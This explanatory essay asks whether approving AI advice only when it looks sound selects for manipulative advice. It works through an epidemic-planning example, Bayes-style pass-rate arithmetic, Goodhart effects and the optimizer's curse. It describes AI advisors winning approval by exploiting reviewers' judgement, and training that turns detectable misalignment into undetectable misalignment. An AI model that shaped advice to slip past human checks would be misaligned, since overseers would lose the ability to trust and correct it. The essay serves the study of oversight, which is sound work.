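# Screening AI advice for plausibility, and whether it selects for persuasive manipulation

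## What is the worry about approving AI advice because it looks sound?

A plausibility check, or sanity check, on AI advice is a rule that people act on an AI system's recommendation only if it looks sound to them. People use this rule when they cannot verify the recommendation itself, because the reasoning is too long to follow or the results will only show years later. The worry is that, although the check removes some bad advice, the bad advice that gets through will be the kind that looks sound.

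Suppose a health ministry faces a new respiratory epidemic and asks a highly capable AI system for plans. Each plan sets out which groups get a vaccine first, when schools and workplaces close, and how hospitals share staff and ventilators. The system's forecasting is so far beyond the ministry's ability that the ministry's experts cannot redo the reasoning. They also cannot test a plan beforehand, because the epidemic will happen only once. They can read each plan, question the system, and compare its answers with what they remember of earlier epidemics. The ministry adopts only the plans that its experts find sensible.

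This looks like ordinary prudence, and probably the least a ministry would do. Parts of the scenario already exist. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, lists examples of governments adopting AI systems. In one, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would join Google's generative AI inside the Pentagon's network. These examples show adoption, but they do not show officials taking strategy from a system whose reasoning they cannot follow, as the ministry in the scenario does.

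### Why advice seemed safer than action

An AI system that only answers questions is usually called an oracle, and the idea is an old one in discussions of AI safety. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, wrote that people kept reinventing the suggestion to build a superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability, and have it answer questions instead of acting in the world. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

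Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a similar distinction between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some chosen quantity. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely intermediate results and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) illustrates the appeal of this distinction with a system asked to prevent human suffering, which comes up with two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would print both and people would choose the cure.

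In that illustration, the tool understands human wishes no better than the agent does, so all of the extra safety comes from the person reading the list. The same holds for the "genie" in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an AI that carries out one command and then waits for the next, if its makers have it describe what it is about to do before it acts. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, asked how much such a preview would help if the AI had its users' values slightly wrong. The description has to be short, so it would leave out most of what would happen. Users would notice the detail that ruins the plan only if the AI pointed it out, and to do that the AI would need some idea that they might mind. An advisor with no idea that the ministry cares about dialysis patients in remote districts will not mention their lost appointments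 in its summary.

Yudkowsky objected more bluntly that even if engineers could seal the system off so completely that it affected the world only by talking to people, "human beings are not secure systems". Both his objection and Grace's concern the same part of the design, the judgement of whoever reads the answer, though Grace's applies even if the AI isn't hostile and Yudkowsky's allows for one that is quite hostile.

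### Terms

The AI system in the example is an advisor, which answers questions or proposes plans but does not act itself. The panel of experts is the reviewer, the person or group that accepts or rejects the advice but cannot fully verify it.

- Soundness is how good the results of following the advice would be. For an epidemic plan this comes down to the deaths, illness and disruption that would follow if the ministry adopted it.
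- Plausibility is how sound the advice looks to the reviewer. It depends on who is looking, and a plan that seems sensible to virologists may seem absurd to hospital managers.
- The pass rate of a given kind of advice is the share of it that the check accepts. Sound plans have one pass rate and unsound plans have another.
- A false pass is a piece of unsound advice that the check accepts.
- Manipulative advice wins acceptance by exploiting weaknesses in the reviewer's judgement rather than by good reasons, whether or not anyone intended it.

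The last clause departs from ordinary usage, in which a manipulator is someone with a purpose, because advice can have the same effect without one. An epidemic plan might open with a very precise forecast, echo the minister's own speeches and leave its shakiest assumption to an annex. This would influence the panel in the same way whether a schemer wrote the plan or a language model learned the style from reports that had been well received.

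Armstrong described a less obvious route to the same result. His example is a plan that consists of killing named people one after another. After the first two deaths, the people carrying it out would grow suspicious and stop, so the plan would not reach its goal. A system that ranks plans by what they would really achieve when humans carry them out will therefore put this one near the bottom. The plans near the top will be ones that nobody wants to stop until it is too late, even if the system has no wish to deceive. Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gave a more modest case, in which a system's responses lead users to ask easy and useless questions, presumably because it can answer those well.

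Commenters on Armstrong's post raised two objections. The first was that the risk depends on how the system ranks plans. If it ranks them only by how well they would work once carried out, the reader's reaction does not affect the score, and nothing pushes the plans towards seductiveness. That pressure appears when the score includes the effects of showing the plan to someone. The second objection was that requiring acceptance might improve the plans, since people would refuse to kill everyone and a plan they refuse is not effective. Both objections seem right. Requiring acceptance favours good plans as well as seductive ones, because reviewers accept both.

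Manipulation doesn't have to involve false statements either. The 2026 forum post suggests that an AI system could often persuade by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. Its author assumes the system is trying hard to mislead. But every honest summary also leaves things out, so the ministry's panel cannot treat an omission as a sign that something is wrong.

### The argument in steps

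With these terms the worry becomes an argument that one can inspect.

1. The reviewer sees the plausibility of the advice and does not see its soundness.
2. Plausibility and soundness can come apart.
3. The check keeps the advice that is plausible and discards the rest.
4. So the unsound advice that survives is the kind that the reviewer cannot detect.
5. So the surviving advice may be more dangerous than advice that nobody has screened.

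Step 1 is true of the ministry by construction, since experts who could see whether advice was sound would not need a plausibility check. In real cases, experts can judge soundness to varying degrees. Armstrong had a reason to expect a wide gap between seeming sound and being sound when the advisor is very capable. Its most effective plan would be a string of instructions to fund a certain laboratory, write to a certain politician or type certain commands, without a heading such as "cure all diseases". People would depend on the advisor's own summary to learn what the instructions add up to. Comparing several summaries and picking the best would not help, because people would not know what plans the summaries described. Armstrong thought spot checks were about the best one could do.

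Step 2 claims only that a gap is possible, and how serious the worry is depends heavily on how common such gaps are. The forum post gives a reason why the advisor's success might widen the gap. An advisor that has been right many times has earned trust, and it presents a false claim the same way it presents true ones, with support from other sources that trace back to the same AI. If the ministry's experts prepare for their meetings with the advisor's briefing notes and literature reviews, then its advice seems plausible to them partly because it agrees with other material the advisor wrote.

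Step 3 restates the definition of the check. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the general form. Each state *s* of a system has a value *G*(*s*) for the true goal and a value *M*(*s*) on a proxy. A regulator who cannot act on *G* permits only states where *M*(*s*) ≥ *c*, where *c* is a threshold the regulator chooses. For the ministry, *G* is soundness, *M* is plausibility, and *c* is how convincing a plan has to be before the experts approve it.

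Step 4 follows almost by logic, because experts who had seen the flaw would have rejected the plan. "Cannot detect" is a little strong, since the approval shows only that these experts did not detect the flaw in the time they had. A different panel might have detected it.

Step 5 is the disputed step, and it does not follow from the others. Step 4 describes what false passes are like but not how many there are. The smugglers who get past a customs post are the ones who hide things well, but that does not mean a country would have less contraband without customs posts. The ministry's panel stops every unsound plan it can see through, and without the panel those plans would go ahead too. The analogy does not settle the matter, though, because smugglers learn where the officers look, and goods with a customs stamp attract less suspicion later.

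### Three meanings of "more dangerous"

Part of the dispute over step 5 comes from the phrase "more dangerous", which can mean that

- a larger share of the accepted advice is unsound,
- each accepted piece of advice carries more expected harm, or
- the total harm from following advice is greater.

These can move in different directions. Suppose the advisor writes one plan for each of 100 districts, and a district whose plan the panel rejects carries on with its usual routine. Of the plans, 80 are sound. Another 16 contain a blunder that the experts can spot, and each of these would do one unit of harm compared with the routine. The last 4 look excellent and hide a serious flaw, and each would do ten units. The panel rejects all 16 blunders and accepts all 4 of the flawed plans that look excellent. Being cautious, it also rejects 20 of the sound plans. (The numbers are invented, and they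 leave out the benefits of the sound plans.)

| | Ministry adopts every plan | Ministry adopts what passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plans adopted | 100 | 64 |
| Unsound plans among them | 20 | 4 |
| Share unsound | 20% | 6.25% |
| Expected harm per adopted plan | 0.56 | 0.625 |
| Total harm | 56 | 40 |

Screening cuts the share of unsound plans by more than two thirds and reduces total harm, but an approved plan has slightly higher expected harm than an unscreened one. This is because the panel also rejected some of the 80 sound plans. If it had approved all of them, the expected harm would have been 40/84, or about 0.48 per plan, which is lower than with no screening.

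Which meaning matters depends on the decision. A minister considering whether to abolish the panel should look at total harm, along with the benefits lost when the panel rejects plans. A district official with one approved plan will find the share and the harm per plan more useful. Unlike the other two, total harm cannot rise when a check only removes plans from a fixed stack, provided that falling back on the routine does no harm. It can rise only if the stack changes, or if the ministry acts on more advice than it otherwise would because it trusts whatever has passed.

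### Selection and adaptation

Selection and adaptation differ in whether the advice itself changes. Selection keeps some pieces of advice and discards others without changing how the advisor produces them. If the 100 district plans were already written when the ministry appointed its panel, the panel can only select. Adaptation changes how the advisor produces advice, because of what has passed or what it expects to pass. The developer might train the next version of the advisor on the panel's verdicts, or the advisor might be able to predict the panel and write with its members in mind. The next 100 plans could then contain fewer blunders. They could also contain more plans that are sound, or more that look excellent but are not, and the ministry could not tell which from the verdicts alone.

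A search falls between selection and adaptation. A ministry that asks for a million plans and keeps the most convincing one is still only selecting, but so large a pool may include very rare plans, among them the irresistible-looking plans with terrible hidden features that some writers call siren worlds. Repeated selection can amount to adaptation. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution, where the survivors of one generation produce the next.

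Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in a paper on British monetary policy, holds that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". For the ministry, the regularity is that most plans that look sensible are sensible, and the pressure comes from adopting or rewarding plans because they look sensible.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting collapse of the link between a goal and its proxy a Goodhart effect, and they sort such effects by cause. Some come from selection alone. Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, so the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than its estimate, which is known as the optimizer's curse. Other effects occur only when someone reacts to how the measure is used. Their example is a story, which they treat as only supposedly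 historical, in which British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people began breeding cobras to kill for the money. A dead cobra had been a fair sign that someone had removed a wild one, but once there was a reward, it might have come from a breeder. Similarly, a panel's good record of approvals from before the advisor began learning from the panel is only weak evidence about later approvals.

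## If the advisor does not react to the check, does the check make advice safer?

If the advisor does not react to the check, the check cannot increase the total harm from following advice, as long as people lose nothing by rejecting advice. But it can increase the expected harm of each piece of advice they accept, and a strict check can increase it a great deal. Both results follow from arithmetic on pass rates.

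### The share rule

Sort the submitted advice into classes, for instance sound, careless and manipulative. Write *s* for a class's share of the submitted advice, *r* for its pass rate, and *p* for the overall pass rate, which is the share of all submitted advice that the check accepts. Out of *N* pieces, *sN* belong to the class, and *rsN* of those pass. The check accepts *pN* pieces altogether. Dividing *rsN* by *pN* gives

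class's share of accepted advice = *s* × *r* / *p*

The overall pass rate is the average of the class pass rates, weighted by each class's share of the advice. A class's share therefore grows if the class passes more often than average and shrinks if it passes less often, regardless of how much harm it does.

This rule is Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in light of some evidence. Here the hypothesis is that a piece of advice belongs to the class, and the evidence is that it passed the check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the theorem with American mortality figures. About 0.87% of Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died during that year. People aged 75 or over made up 6% of the population but 57% of the deaths. A group containing only people aged 75 or over would therefore have a death rate of about 8.2%, more than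 nine times the rate in the whole population, even though selecting the group caused no deaths.

A forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, applies the theorem to AI systems themselves. Only one in ten of a developer's training ideas produces an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developer intends. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. If only 1% of models are aligned and they pass a weaker test just twice as often as misaligned ones, passing raises the chance to about 2%.

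These figures hold only if the test does not influence how the developer makes the models. If the developer trained each model to pass, the post's author expects the chance would drop back to about 10%, because training would turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. The author admits that the 10% is a judgement about training, whereas the 50% follows from the set-up.

### Three kinds of advice

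Suppose the advisor submits 1,000 epidemic plans, of which 900 are sound, 80 are carelessly wrong and 20 are manipulative. The panel is cautious and approves 70% of the sound plans. It approves 10% of the careless ones, whose mistakes are mostly visible, and 95% of the manipulative ones, which are good at winning approval. (These rates are invented and do not come from experiments on human reviewers.)

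| | Submitted | Pass rate | Accepted | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 900 | 70% | 630 | 90% | 95.9% |
| Carelessly wrong | 80 | 10% | 8 | 8% | 1.2% |
| Manipulative | 20 | 95% | 19 | 2% | 2.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 65.7% | 657 | 100% | 100% |

The panel does what the ministry hired it to do and cuts the unsound share of plans from 10% to 4.1%. But the manipulative share rises from 2% to 2.9%, even though the panel removes one manipulative plan, because it also removes 270 sound ones. The change is much larger among unsound plans, where the manipulative share rises from 20% of those submitted to 70% of those approved.

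Blood screening has had a similar result. *Residual risk of transfusion-transmitted infection*, a study of Korean blood donations from 2000 to 2010, reports that better tests and the exclusion of high-risk donors have reduced the risk of infectious donations entering the blood supply. The remaining risk comes mainly from donations made in the window period, the time after infection when the tests cannot yet detect the virus. These donations account for most of the remaining risk because the tests catch the other infectious donations, so their large share is no reason to stop testing.

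Comparing what a check misses with what it catches can mislead. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* reviews research on cancers that appear between one screening mammogram and the next. Doctors find these cancers at a more advanced stage than the ones that screening detects, and the patients' survival is worse. But in the few studies that made the comparison, they resembled cancers in women who had no screening.

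To find out whether approved advice is more dangerous than unscreened advice, the ministry has to compare the 657 approved plans with the original 1,000. The equivalent mistake here would be to compare the unsound plans that the panel approved, of which 19 out of 27 were manipulative, with the unsound plans it rejected, of which 1 out of 73 was. That comparison mainly shows which flaws the panel can detect.

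### Harm per accepted plan and harm in total

That comparison depends on how much harm each kind of plan does. Suppose a careless plan does 1 unit of harm and a manipulative plan does 100, because its flaw stays hidden until much of the damage has happened. If the ministry adopted all 1,000 plans, the careless ones would do 80 units of harm and the manipulative ones 2,000, an expected harm of 2.08 units per plan. With the panel, those totals fall to 8 and 1,900, or 1.91 units per submitted plan but 2.90 per accepted plan.

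As with the 100 district plans, the check cannot increase total harm, whatever the numbers, because rejecting a plan can only reduce harm. Even a panel that rejected every sound plan and approved every manipulative one would add no harm to a fixed set of plans.

Harm per accepted plan goes up when the panel removes a larger share of the plans than of the harm. Here the panel removes 34% of the plans but only 8% of the harm. With the same pass rates, harm per accepted plan would rise whenever a manipulative plan did more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a careless one. The panel could prevent the rise by approving 99% of the sound plans or by rejecting a third of the manipulative ones.

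Which measure the ministry should use depends on what happens after a rejection. If the panel judges each district's plan once, and a district whose plan is rejected keeps its usual routine, loss per submitted plan is the right measure, and the panel reduces it. If the ministry needs one national plan and keeps asking until the panel approves one, it will adopt exactly one plan with or without a panel. Its expected loss is then 2.90 with the panel and 2.08 without, so on harm alone it would do better to adopt the first plan it receives.

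This calculation assumes that each request is an independent draw from the same mix. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes the same assumption when it concludes that a developer can discard failed models and retrain until one passes, and still have a 50% chance of an aligned model. A commenter objected that the training ideas may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying will get a passing model either way, so it has only a 10% chance of being aligned, unless the developer treats the string of failures as a warning. The ministry gets all its plans from one advisor, so their flaws may be related in the same way, apart from anything a long search might turn up.

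The figures so far also leave out the benefit of sound plans, and including it can reverse both conclusions. Suppose each sound plan brings 20 units of benefit. A panel that judges each plan once then avoids 172 units of harm but loses 5,400 units of benefit by rejecting 270 sound plans. The ministry that asks until one plan passes is now better off with the panel. Its chance of getting a sound plan rises from 90% to 95.9%, which adds about 1.18 units of expected benefit, while its expected harm rises by 0.82.

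A check can also increase total harm if it makes people follow advice they would otherwise have ignored. Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that attaching warnings to some false headlines led people to see the headlines without warnings as more accurate. District officials could draw the same inference from a panel that rejects a third of plans, although the study was of news readers. Suppose that without a panel the officials would have followed a random half of the plans, at an expected loss of 1.04 per submitted plan. If they now follow every plan the panel approves, the expected loss rises to 1.91. In this example, the panel reduces total harm only if officials would have followed at least 92% of the plans without it.

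### When passing is evidence against soundness

In the three-class example, approval is evidence that a plan is sound, because sound plans pass 70% of the time and unsound plans, careless and manipulative combined, pass 27% of the time. If unsound plans passed more often than sound ones, approval would be evidence that a plan is unsound. This follows from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the weak likelihood principle, that evidence supports a hypothesis if and only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

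Suppose 10% of plans are unsound, and the panel approves 90% of the unsound plans but only 30% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 plans, it approves 90 unsound and 270 sound ones, so 25% of the approved plans are unsound. Only 10 of the 640 rejected plans are unsound, so the ministry would do far better to pick one of those at random. If the districts do nothing new when the panel rejects their plans, even this panel slightly reduces total harm, because it stops 10% of the unsound plans. But it also stops 70% of the sound ones.

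This reversal requires a panel that errs in a consistent direction, because random mistakes would not produce it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, plausibility would be soundness plus random noise, and plans that pass a high threshold would still be sounder on average than the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe measures that err consistently outside their normal range, such as a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. Experts might likewise underrate plans that are better than any they have seen.

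Suppose the best plan is to vaccinate schoolchildren before the elderly, because in this epidemic children spread the disease to their grandparents and the vaccine works poorly in old people. An expert who remembers earlier epidemics, in which protecting the elderly first saved the most lives, may find this plan absurd. Repeating the earlier policy would look sensible but lead to thousands more deaths. The ministry consults the advisor because the advisor knows things that the experts do not, and its most valuable advice will often be something they would not have thought of.

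A reversal is more likely when more of the sound advice is surprising. Suppose the panel approves 95% of sound plans that match its experience, 10% of sound plans that contradict it, and 60% of unsound plans. If more than about 41% of sound plans contradict the panel's experience, a plan that passes is less likely to be sound than it was before the check. This seems unlikely for routine questions, such as how many masks to order, and more likely for questions that experts have got wrong for years.

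The ministry cannot detect a reversal by counting approvals. The panel in the example approves 36% of all plans, and 25% of the plans it approves are unsound. A panel that approved 39% of the sound plans and 9% of the unsound ones would also approve 36% overall, but only 2.5% of its approved plans would be unsound. To tell the two panels apart, someone would have to find out which plans were sound, for instance by following up old approvals and rejections after the results came in.

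Repeating a helpful check can also make it harmful. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* suggests that several fairly good, independent detectors could together be as good as one excellent detector. This works if each detector is fairly good at catching every kind of failure. Suppose instead that the ministry sends the three kinds of plan through several panels in a row. Each panel has the pass rates from the three-class example, and having passed one panel does not change a plan's chance of passing the next.

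| | No panel | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans adopted out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 657 | 460 | 326 |
| Unsound share | 10% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Manipulative share | 2% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Loss per accepted plan | 2.08 | 2.90 | 3.93 | 5.26 |
| Loss per submitted plan | 2.08 | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.71 |

The first panel removes most of the careless plans. The second barely changes the share of plans that are unsound, because 70% of the unsound plans that reach it are manipulative, and with that mix unsound plans pass about as often as sound ones. By the third panel nearly all the unsound plans are manipulative, and they pass more often than sound plans do, so the panel's approval is evidence that a plan is unsound. Total harm still falls with each panel, but slowly, and the panels also reject hundreds of the ministry's sound plans.

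### Strict checks and rare failures

A check with overall pass rate *p* can multiply any class's share of the advice by at most 1/*p*, because no class can pass more than 100% of the time, so *r* in the share rule is at most 1. The panel that approves 65.7% of plans can multiply the manipulative share by at most 1.52, which would take it from 2% to about 3%. Selecting only people over 75 keeps 6% of Americans, so it could have multiplied the share of people who died by almost 17, but it actually multiplied it by about nine.

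The limit grows quickly as the check becomes stricter. For example, one kind of manipulative advice might make up one in a thousand submitted pieces.

| Share of all advice that the check accepts | Largest possible share of this kind among accepted advice |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

A lenient check can therefore raise the manipulative share only a little, while a very strict one could turn a rare failure into the usual result. But 1/*p* is only an upper limit. If a strict check rejects manipulative advice as often as other advice, the manipulative share stays the same. The effect depends on how the reviewers make the check stricter. If they demand that advice be more convincing, sound advice will often fail while manipulative advice mostly still passes, which brings the share close to the limit. If they start testing for something that manipulative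 advice cannot fake, its pass rate falls faster than the average and its share shrinks.

The same limit applies to harm. Accepted advice cannot do more total harm than all the submitted advice would have done, so its average harm per piece is at most 1/*p* times the average for all submitted advice. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this limit to design a cautious AI system called a quantilizer. It ranks an ordinary set of actions, such as those a person might take, by expected value and picks one at random from the top few per cent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her result that choosing from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm, in expectation, as choosing at random from the whole set, and choosing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. This holds even if the ranking ignores something important.

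MIRI also lists limits of Taylor's method, and they apply to plausibility checks. The guarantee depends heavily on the set of ordinary actions, because a tenfold increase in harm may be tolerable only if the harm was small to begin with. The method also works poorly when the system chooses repeatedly. The ministry would have this problem if the harm came from a combination of plans, such as two districts' plans that each rely on the other district's hospital for overflow patients. A check that accepts 10% of plans can make each plan in such a pair up to ten times as common, and the pair up to a hundred times as common.

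*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes an extreme case of this limit. A user asks an AI system that predicts text what would follow if something very unlikely had happened. For example, the user might ask for a research paper, published within the next year, that completely solves the problem of making powerful AI safe. The system has to work out how such a paper could have come about. Human researchers would probably not finish in a year, but a hostile superintelligence that wanted to manipulate readers could publish something that looked like a solution. The more unlikely the user's condition, the more likely the second explanation becomes relative to the first.

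Suppose the predictor gives a one in a thousand chance to such a superintelligence existing, and assumes it would certainly produce the paper. About 1% of the predicted papers would come from the superintelligence if humans had a one in ten chance of writing the paper, and about 91% would if humans had a one in ten thousand chance. According to the cited paper, the danger begins where the condition is less probable than the superintelligence. More exactly, it begins where the predicted paper is less likely to appear by ordinary means than the superintelligence is to exist, since the overall probability of the predicted paper can't fall below that of a superintelligence certain to write it. The argument assumes the predictor weighs explanations consistently, which real systems may not do.

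The paper also gives an example that involves no hostility. In 1990, a request for an exceptionally strong game of chess would most likely have produced a game between top human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have produced one played by a computer. The standard for a strong game could be the same in both years, but by 2022 machines played far more of the games that met it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that if a source can satisfy any condition, no condition can lower its probability below the starting value. The share rule gives the same result for advice that always passes, since 1/*p* is never less than 1. A check therefore raises the share of such advice unless it also accepts everything else, in which case the share stays the same.

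## Why is approved advice overrated even when nobody deceives?

A panel that approves plans because they look good also selects for its own errors, so the plans it approves are usually worse than they look. This happens even if its judgement is unbiased and nobody tries to mislead it. The share rule sorted plans into a few classes, but measuring the overrating requires treating soundness and plausibility as quantities.

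### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who takes the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment grows to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

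Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof. The option the analyst chooses has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. Since the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's error must average zero or more.

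Disappointment is greatest when the three options have equal value. If the options differ widely, the analyst usually picks the best one and the disappointment is smaller. Smith and Winkler originally understated the disappointment in this case because of a mistake in their simulation, which they corrected in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. When they are two apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05, even though the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time.

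The analyst can overestimate an option's value without having chosen badly. Here all three options were worthless, so there was nothing better to pick. Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse lies in the overly optimistic estimate of the chosen option's value.

### The satisficer's curse

The ministry's panel passes or rejects each plan instead of ranking them, so the closer result is in *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013). A satisficer accepts anything good enough. Marks describes how people systematically overvalue any uncertain prospect they choose because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold, and he regards the optimizer's curse as a special case.

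Suppose many equally competent panels judged the same plan, and their estimates averaged out to its true value. If the ministry heard only from the panels whose estimates cleared the threshold, it would hear only the higher estimates, whose average would be above the true value.

Smith and Winkler found that the optimizer's curse weakens when the estimates tend to be wrong together, because an error that raises every estimate equally does not make the wrong option more likely to be chosen. Shared errors do not weaken the curse that affects a pass-or-reject check in this way. If all 100 district plans rest on the same optimistic guess about how fast the vaccine will arrive, that guess can push many of them over the threshold.

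### How large the overrating is

Suppose a plan's plausibility is its soundness plus a persuasive component, such as clear charts or a familiar tone. Across all submitted plans, the two parts are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A plan with a soundness of 0 is exactly as good as the district's usual routine. The panel approves any plan with a plausibility of at least 2.

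About 8% of plans pass. On average they appear to be worth 2.64 but are actually worth 1.32. This is exactly half because soundness and persuasion have equal variance, so each accounts for half of an approved plan's apparent value on average. If persuasion had a variance of 4, approved plans would be worth only a fifth of what they seemed.

The panel is still useful. Submitted plans have an average soundness of 0, while approved plans average 1.32. Half of the submitted plans are worse than the routine, compared with about 4% of the approved ones. Raising the threshold to 3 would increase the average soundness of approved plans to 1.75. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of overrating a regressional Goodhart effect, and they consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure.

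So the effect disappoints the ministry, but it doesn't make the panel harmful unless the ministry loses something by expecting too much. This might happen if each plan costs the equivalent of 1.5 units to carry out. A threshold of 2 then seems to leave a safe margin, but the average approved plan loses 0.18 units. The ministry could avoid this loss by halving the estimates.

### Berkson's paradox

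In this model, persuasiveness and soundness are independent across all submitted plans, but among approved plans they have a correlation of about −0.73. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. It arises because a plan needs enough of the two qualities combined to be approved, so an approved plan with little of one must have a lot of the other.

Approved plans with an average persuasive component are worth 2.37 on average, compared with 0.80 for those whose persuasive component is two standard deviations higher. An official who reviewed the approved plans would notice that the best-presented ones tended to have the weakest content, and might well conclude that the advisor was using good writing to hide weak plans. The advisor does not do this in the model, and the official would find no such pattern after including the rejected plans.

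The ministry can still use this pattern if it can tell how polished a plan is. Among the plans that passed, it should expect less from the more polished ones. Even those are better than the average submitted plan, which is worth 0.

### Uneven errors can make a check harmful

The normal model assumes that the panel judges every plan equally well. Suppose instead that its accuracy varies across ten plans. Five make small adjustments to familiar policies, and each is worth 10 units. The other five rely on untried ideas, and each would do 20 units of harm. The panel's estimates are right on average for both groups, but their standard deviation is 2 for the familiar plans and 100 for the untried ones.

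If the ministry picked a plan at random, it would lose 5 units on average. If it picks the plan that looks best, it gets an untried one about 90% of the time and loses about 17 units on average. Some of the five wild estimates will nearly always be far too high, so an untried plan usually looks better than any familiar one.

A pass-or-reject check has the same problem only when it is strict.

| Estimate needed to pass | Familiar plans that pass | Untried plans that pass | Average value of an approved plan |
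|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 100% | −5 |
| 0 | nearly 100% | 42% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 50% | 38% | −3.0 |
| 15 | 0.6% | 36% | −19.5 |

A low threshold improves the average plan by removing more than half of the harmful ones. Raising the threshold from 0 to 15 removes almost all of the good plans but hardly any more of the bad ones, so the approved plans are much worse than unscreened ones.

Denrell and Liu (2012), cited in a comment on the forum post *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions*, found that if the reliability of the estimates varies enough between options, the option with the highest estimate is predictably the wrong choice. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* simulates a case where some regions are noisier than others. There, drawing more samples and keeping the best-looking one lowers the true value of the result, until it is worse than a random draw.

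How often a real panel is in this position depends on whether the plans it finds hardest to judge are also the worst ones. If the untried plans were worth 30 units each, the same wild estimates would favour the better plans. Most untested changes to a working health system probably make it worse, which is some reason to expect that the hardest plans to judge are the worst. But some untried plans, such as the one to vaccinate schoolchildren first, would be better than any familiar one.

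### Heavy-tailed errors can use up the benefit

The normal model also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. A plan with a very high plausibility score is therefore most likely to be both fairly sound and fairly persuasive, because an extreme amount of either quality would be much rarer.

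Heavy-tailed distributions, which fit such things as financial returns, have far more extreme values. If the persuasive component is heavy-tailed and soundness is not, a plan with a very high score most likely got there through one enormous error. The table compares the normal model with one in which the persuasive component still has mean 0 and variance 1 but is heavy-tailed. (It follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled.)

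| Threshold | Average soundness of approved plans, normal error | Average soundness of approved plans, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 3.15 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |

At a threshold of 2, the ministry could hardly tell heavy-tailed error from normal error. At 6, about one plan in 900 passes under heavy-tailed error, compared with one in 90,000 under normal error, and most of the extra plans pass because they are persuasive.

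Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, described this pattern and applied it to people rating research plans written by AI systems. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state the result as a theorem. Let *V* be the true value, with a finite mean, and *X* the error, and accept only what satisfies *V* + *X* ≥ *t*. Suppose that

- *X* and *V* are independent,
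- *X* is subexponential, which means that for two independent draws *X*₁ and *X*₂, the ratio P(*X*₁ + *X*₂ > *x*) / P(*X* > *x*) approaches 2 as *x* grows, and
- large values of *V* are sufficiently rarer than large values of *X*, so that *t*ᵖ P(*V* > *t*) / P(*X* > *t*) approaches 0 for some *p* > 1.

Then, as *t* grows, the average value of *V* among accepted items approaches its average among all items. The 2 appears in the second condition because a large sum of two errors almost always comes from one enormous error, which could be either of the two. Such a sum is therefore about twice as likely as a single error that large. Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse. If *X* is independent of *V* and has light enough tails, as a normal error does, and *V* has no upper limit, then the average value of accepted items grows without limit as the threshold rises.

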